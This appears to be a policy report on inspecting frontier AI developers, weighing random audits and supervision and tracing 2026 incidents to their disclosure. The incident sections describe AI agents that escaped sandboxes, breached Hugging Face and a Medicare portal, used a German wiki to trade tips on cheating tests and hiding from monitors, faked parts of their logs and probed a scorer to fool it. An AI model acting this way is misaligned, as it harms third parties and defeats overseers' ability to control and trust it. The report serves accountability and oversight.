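| Employment, sales, credit rating and survival | No detectable harm | |

The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so an employer could not have produced the improvement just by leaving injuries off a form for the inspector. But the study was not a full randomised trial. According to the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its sample, so they had to find similar workplaces themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

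A later federal study used a true lottery, in which OSHA's software randomly picked workplaces to inspect from lists of those with high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The study relied on employers' own injury reports, which an inspection can distort in either direction. An inspected employer may keep better records, or may report less in the hope of avoiding another visit. But the California study found a fall of similar size in insurance data, so the improvement was probably real.

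These results are good evidence that random visits can reduce harm without destroying jobs. They don't show how much harm similar visits would prevent at AI companies, where the hazards are newer and inspectors have less experience with them.

### Proposals for inspecting AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should use supervisors with broad powers only when no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

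Dedicated continuous supervision is a more intensive form of inspection in which officials monitor one company all year instead of visiting at intervals. They may demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Banking regulators already work this way. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervisors can do much of the work remotely, so they don't need to be based in the company's offices.

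Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the audit's result.

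Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Because Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as California, a developer could have a year of serious events that fell just outside that definition and still pass the audit.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to a report that month by the news agency ANI. It is unclear whether any evaluator has started work under these pledges.

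The policy writer Leicht argued the same month that the US government should back such evaluators instead of letting the companies decide what access to give them. The evaluators would investigate incidents and also stay inside each company permanently, reading logs and internal messages and talking to executives. He pointed out that the evaluators who examined one recent incident had only six days. He doubted that Congress would act in time, so he proposed that the White House start by telling the companies what it expects and formalise the arrangement later.

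The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) proposes letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. It argues that this requires California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays the inspector | Guaranteed access | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
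| Wills's regulatory supervision | Government selects; funding still to be settled | Whatever supervisors' legal powers allow | Proposal |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | Government selects; in banking, companies usually pay through fees | Almost any document, meeting or employee | Proposal |
| Illinois audit | The developer selects and pays | Material reasonably necessary for the audit | Enacted; first audits due in 2028 |
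| Evaluators that developers promised | No public rule settles either | None in law | Voluntary pledges |
| Leicht's government-backed evaluators | Government would send them; funding still to be settled | Logs, internal messages and executives, if the government insists | Proposal |
| *Trust but Verify* | State bodies would check companies' claims, with help from outside assessors | The disclosures that SB 53 requires | SB 53 in force; no compulsory audit |

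As of late 2026, none of these arrangements gives an American overseer a routine way to check a developer's logs for unreported incidents.

### Objections to inspection

Inspectors who spend years with a company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. This is regulatory capture, and it is worse when inspectors have discretion, because a lenient decision is then hard to spot. Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Leicht replies that capture is a bigger danger while developers can choose whether to admit evaluators. His argument also applies to Illinois, where a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year. Developers could not do this if the state assigned the auditors.

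Capture is harder to avoid because there are few experts. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency office, and one of the group's advisers now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show bias, but a strict ban on them would leave an overseer with few people to hire.

Continuous inspection is expensive, and OSHA could never afford it. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) notes that the agency oversees about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them. There are far fewer frontier developers. Placing 20 inspectors at each of five companies, at $400,000 a person, would cost $40 million a year, or $8 million per company. That is 1.6% of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Finding 100 qualified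 people would probably be harder than paying them, and Leicht thinks the government currently lacks the expertise.

An inspector with access to model weights or trade secrets is another person who could leak them, so examining such material on the company's premises would be safer than taking copies. Supervisors also usually promise confidentiality, so the public cannot tell whether they are too lenient. They could still publish how many logs they checked, how many unreported events they found and what they did about them. Illinois requires its audit reports to be published.

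A company may also behave well only during inspections. It could turn on all its monitors and postpone its riskiest training runs for the week of a visit. An annual audit is particularly easy to prepare for. In the federal programme that Johnson and colleagues studied, employers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Inspectors of AI companies could also ask for logs from randomly chosen past weeks. If monitors covered 95% of sessions during inspections and 20% at other times, the company was probably staging its compliance.

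The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors depend on the company to tell them what there is to inspect. Even 20 inspectors cannot read everything that thousands of agents produce, so they rely on the company's summaries. They can choose their own samples from the raw logs, but the company could leave sessions out of the index they choose from. Comparing the number of indexed sessions with the cloud provider's bills would help reveal large omissions.

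Inspectors could also plant known failures in a test environment and see how many reach the company's summaries. If they planted 20 and the summaries mentioned only five, inspectors should not assume that other failures didn't happen just because the summaries omit them. None of this would catch an agreement that executives made in conversation, so inspectors still need a whistleblowing channel.

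### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an overseer can carry out 100 investigations a year, each requiring the same resources, and receives 100 alarms. It sorts the alarms by how likely each is to reveal a serious incident. It can also check randomly chosen logs, and expects 8% of those checks to find an unreported serious incident.

| Type of investigation | Number available | Chance of finding a serious incident |
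|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 20 | 50% |
| Moderate alarm | 30 | 20% |
| Weak alarm | 50 | 5% |
| Random check | As many as it can afford | 8% |

The overseer should expect to find 18.5 serious incidents if it follows up every alarm, and 20 if it follows up only the strong and moderate alarms and uses the remaining resources for 50 random checks. It should work down the list of alarms until following up the next one would be expected to find fewer serious incidents than random checks using the same resources.

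Random checks may prevent incidents as well as find them. If each check prevented 0.15 incidents on average, its total value would be 0.23, higher than the 0.2 from answering a moderate alarm. The overseer would then find or prevent more incidents by doing more random checks and answering fewer moderate alarms. But employees and customers who get no answer may stop raising alarms, so the overseer should probably still answer the moderate ones.

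The overseer cannot know the 8% figure until it has made some random checks. It could start by reserving a fifth of its budget for them and adjust the share each year. It should adjust slowly, because 20 checks that find nothing are still consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. The reserve also protects against flooding, where a company files so many reports that investigating them would use up the money for random checks.

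With so few developers, it makes more sense to pick random sessions, projects or weeks to inspect than to pick random companies. Not every session, project or week needs the same chance of being chosen. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspection was likely to help most. But an overseer should not rely on reported incidents to decide where to inspect. The Center for Progressive Reform warns that targeting by injury rate misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately.

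An overseer could instead give every project at least a small chance of selection and riskier projects a higher chance, judging risk by facts such as the model's abilities and internet access. When it estimates the total number of events, it can correct for the unequal chances by counting an event from a project with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten events, and an event from a project with a one-in-two chance as two.

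## Tracing the AI incidents of 2026 from event to disclosure

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered or misused other organisations' computer systems. American law did not require the developers to make these incidents public, so people learned of each one only when a victim, an outsider or the developer chose to reveal it. The table gives the known dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
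|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from late May; attribution on 20 July | By late July; exact date unknown | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August; day unknown | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May, for two to three months | Weeks before 4 September, according to unnamed insiders | By 7 September; exact date unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
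| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, use at least 12 more sites | Partly May to July; full range unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Anthropic |
| Meta test incident | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 August | Between late July and 10 August | Meta |
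| Google test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A long gap between an event and the developer's knowledge of it suggests weak detection. If the developer knew about the event but took a long time to disclose it, the developer may have withheld the information, or no rule may have required disclosure, or both.

### The Hugging Face breach

The intruders entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to a summary of its timeline by the writer Dubach. Three days later, Hugging Face published an account of the attack. It had worked out that autonomous AI agents were responsible, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company did not yet know which model they ran on.

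OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, its staff had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it the next day, staff found Hugging Face login credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

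One day from attribution to announcement is fast. But the same report shows that OpenAI had received several warnings before the breach:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages on a shared server and using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
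- **5 July.** After the shared server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

The first warning came about six weeks before the breach and the second two weeks before. OpenAI says that the managers responsible for incidents did not understand on 5 July that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Detection was weak in that employees saw the behaviour, but no one with the authority to stop the tests did so in response.

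When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The announcement mentioned none of the earlier warnings. Two months earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet, so "highly isolated" at best described the environment's design. There is no evidence that whoever wrote the announcement knew this. OpenAI had labelled the findings preliminary, and it disclosed more at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before the full report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

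A second statement was accurate but narrow. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the August report, another internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own compromised server on 19 July. The July statement did not cover that model, which was not intended for release and had not attacked Hugging Face, so a reader in July could have believed that the problem was confined to one retired prototype.

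OpenAI was fairly candid about the breach once it had made the connection, and its August report includes much that embarrasses the company. But this is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it is unlikely to be found out. By 20 July Hugging Face knew the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI must have thought discovery almost certain, and even a purely self-interested company would report in that position. A disclosure OpenAI made the day before the announcement is better evidence of candour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI disclosed it had paused a different pre-release model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. KQED mentions no outsider who had forced that disclosure.

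### The hearing in California

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and the state's emergency office, Cal OES (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He said the state had learned of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosures.

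Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI had not met the threshold, which did not answer her question. She said the law had "gaping holes" and that the companies' voluntary accounts had probably told the state more than SB 53 would have. Snow said his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. The office had also briefed developers on their duties and was writing procedures for handling reports of extreme events.

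John Lindsay of OpenAI told the committees that three unusual conditions had coincided: a message channel the agents had improvised, a highly persistent internal model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Only the first surprised the company, which had trained the model to be persistent and had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. Lindsay declined to classify the event legally until OpenAI had finished investigating.

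The lack of a compulsory report was therefore a gap in the rules. OpenAI can hardly have gamed the trigger by reading it narrowly if the overseer read it the same way. It is less clear whether European rules required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* observes that EU reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already selling a version of that model with its safeguards on, so the argument would not apply to the whole incident. OpenAI told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear which authorities it contacted, or when.

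### The terms that outside investigators accepted

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. Using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

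OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They also found that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, which matters to any overseer that relies on a developer's logs. The faking appeared in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined and was always small in scale.

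OpenAI set the limits of the investigation:

| Term | What the investigators accepted |
|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later |
| Excluded events | Earlier incidents in training; the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| Excluded questions | How OpenAI investigated the breach, and how it planned to prevent another |
| Time on site | Two days at first, six in the end |
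| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The agents' first recorded attempt to get out was on 8 May, 74 days before OpenAI's attribution, counting both dates. The permitted dates cover only 18 of those days. They leave out late May, when employees first saw the agents using the internet, and 19 July, when agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The 27 June alert fell inside the permitted dates, but the investigators did not examine whether staff had responded to it properly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly touched on the company's organisational failures.

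The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this pressure had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI's choice of dates and questions changed what outsiders could learn, which is gaming in the broad sense even though it broke no rule. OpenAI may not have meant to protect itself. A company in an emergency might reasonably ask a team of three to concentrate on the week of the attack. OpenAI also published the May and June warnings itself and invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them fuller data after they complained of gaps. But no independent person has publicly examined what its managers did with the warnings, which is the part of the story most likely to embarrass them.

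### The German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German site for programmers that anyone could edit. From May, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it and turned it into a message board, where they swapped advice on cheating in tests and hiding from monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* puts the total at up to 18,000 edits over three months.

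The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known about the edits for weeks and had kept them quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation.

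OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the wiki did not belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared but did not say when it had learned of it. The company compared the incident to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

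The point about standards is fair, since no American law required a report. The point about relevance is weaker, because OpenAI's technical report includes events that the company considered unconnected to the breach. These include the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and a separate research project in May whose agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. The company could also have included a paragraph about the wiki.

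Some of the evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from outside the company. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. That seems likely, though we can't tell from the visits how senior the visitors were or whom they told. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

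On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report before 4 September, it used a confidential channel as the EU intended and merely kept the matter from the public. If it filed afterwards, the Commission may have learned of the incident only because journalists already had. The Commission could settle this by publishing the filing date.

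The evidence of gaming is strongest for this incident. OpenAI apparently knew about it, had an obvious occasion to disclose it and waited until others published. But the accounts of what happened inside the company come from unnamed people, and even if they are accurate, American law allowed OpenAI to wait. Showing illegal concealment would require proof that OpenAI had missed a European deadline or broken some other duty.

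### Evidence that outsiders found later

Within days, researchers had found more sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and others that traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics. Agents also took public data from an FBI crime-statistics site, using access keys that other people had left exposed online. The researchers stressed that nobody had broken into a private FBI database.

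The new traces came from before and after the period covered by the researchers' first report. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory that dates similar behaviour to March, before any event in OpenAI's technical report. Agents that could not retrieve data in the ordinary way were already probing public data providers for weaknesses.

OpenAI had said on 28 July that its review was turning up "a small number of cases" in which agents had used exposed credentials on other services. The researchers' discoveries do not disprove that statement, because they concern a separate group of agents and several of the sites required no credentials. OpenAI may have missed these sites, or found them and judged them too minor to mention. Its search records would show which, but nobody outside the company has seen them.

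### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

| Stage | If OpenAI discovered it on 1 August | If OpenAI discovered it on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 44 days | 74 days |
| Discovery to notice | 40 days | 10 days |
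| Total | 84 days | 84 days |

Weak detection therefore caused more than half of the delay, whichever day in August OpenAI discovered the access. The rest came after the discovery. If OpenAI had been subject to a 15-day deadline like California's, it would have met the deadline only if it had discovered the access on 26 August or later.

The second stage may have an innocent explanation. Lindsay told the California hearing that the Hugging Face investigation involved billions of agent actions, and staff could have needed time to confirm what one agent had done in Australia. However, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials. By September it was also under more pressure, as Reuters had exposed the wiki six days before OpenAI notified Australia. The timing may be a coincidence, and only internal messages could show whether the story hastened the notice.

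Slow notice is common in this field. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare payments. The agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach. Even on the worst assumption, OpenAI was quicker than that. But the comparison mostly shows that a duty to notify achieves little when nobody enforces the deadline.

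### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar events. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that a partner running the tests had left the internet connected by mistake, although the model's instructions said it had no access. The organisations' names closely resembled those of the practice targets. Anthropic halted the tests, informed the organisations and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

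According to the Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and the earliest breach dated from April. At least 82 days therefore passed before Anthropic noticed the first one. The logs had existed all along, but nobody had searched them for this kind of event.

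So detection was weak here too, but the disclosure looks more candid than OpenAI's, because no victim or journalist had publicly accused Anthropic of anything. The timing also favoured disclosure, because the second company to admit a problem attracts less blame than the first, and outsiders had just gained a reason to look for more cases. Anthropic may have acted out of duty while also seeing these advantages.

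Anthropic's log search did not give a complete count. Lemieux and Abouzeid now list four Anthropic incidents, and Reuters reported the disclosure of the fourth in September. It is unclear whether the fourth was in the logs that Anthropic searched. If it was, the search missed one of the four listed incidents.

Guru raised another gap in SB 53. One of the models involved in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and reports about such models are voluntary. Lowering the harm threshold for reporting would therefore not make a report of that incident mandatory.

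In late July KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had no incidents. By 10 August Snow had listed Meta among the companies whose systems had gained unauthorised access to real businesses. We don't know when Meta's incident happened or when Meta discovered it, so we cannot tell whether Meta had withheld the news or had only recently looked for incidents, as Anthropic had.

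Google's test incident has no known dates at all, which makes any verdict on Google's conduct a guess.

### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget, it wanted both a duty to monitor models for attacks on third parties' confidential information and stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

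Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could give established companies a "moat", because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

The competitive advantage is probably narrower than he suggests. Start-ups that do not train frontier models would stay exempt unless California widened the law, so the advantage would be over other frontier developers. OpenAI says it has already tightened its own controls at "great cost", and a law that made its rivals do the same would remove the disadvantage of having gone first. That reason for supporting the rule is selfish, but common and fairly harmless.

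A more serious concern is which incidents the proposal would cover. It fits the Hugging Face breach well but not the German wiki, which anyone could edit, so the agents could use it as a message board without compromising confidential information. If Reuters's sources are right that officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, OpenAI may have known about it when it made the proposal. It may have written the test around the Hugging Face breach only because that was the one case everybody was discussing. Even so, legislators should be careful about adopting a definition from a company that knows of incidents they have not heard about.

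Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project wants to expand the current laws so that the public hears about such incidents whichever company they come from. OpenAI's September disclosure policy partly serves this aim, but the company can withdraw it at any time.

By December 2026 California had made no known change to SB 53's reporting trigger.

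### Official inquiries

Several authorities have asked for internal records that could establish intent. Axios reports that in the week of 24 August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Preservation requests are useful because a company that deletes messages after receiving one may face penalties for the deletion itself.

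California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest by suing OpenAI in November. In Congress, Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November. It is unclear whether Congress has scheduled any, or whether Alabama's inquiry has produced findings.

A court can compel answers that voluntary investigators agreed not to seek. For the Hugging Face breach, the useful records are the notes of whoever decided on 27 June that the test could continue, and any messages in which the team that saw the agents online in May reported this to a manager. For the wiki, investigators need the date OpenAI first linked the edits to its agents, and the drafts of the August report, which would show whether anyone proposed including the wiki and, if so, who took it out.
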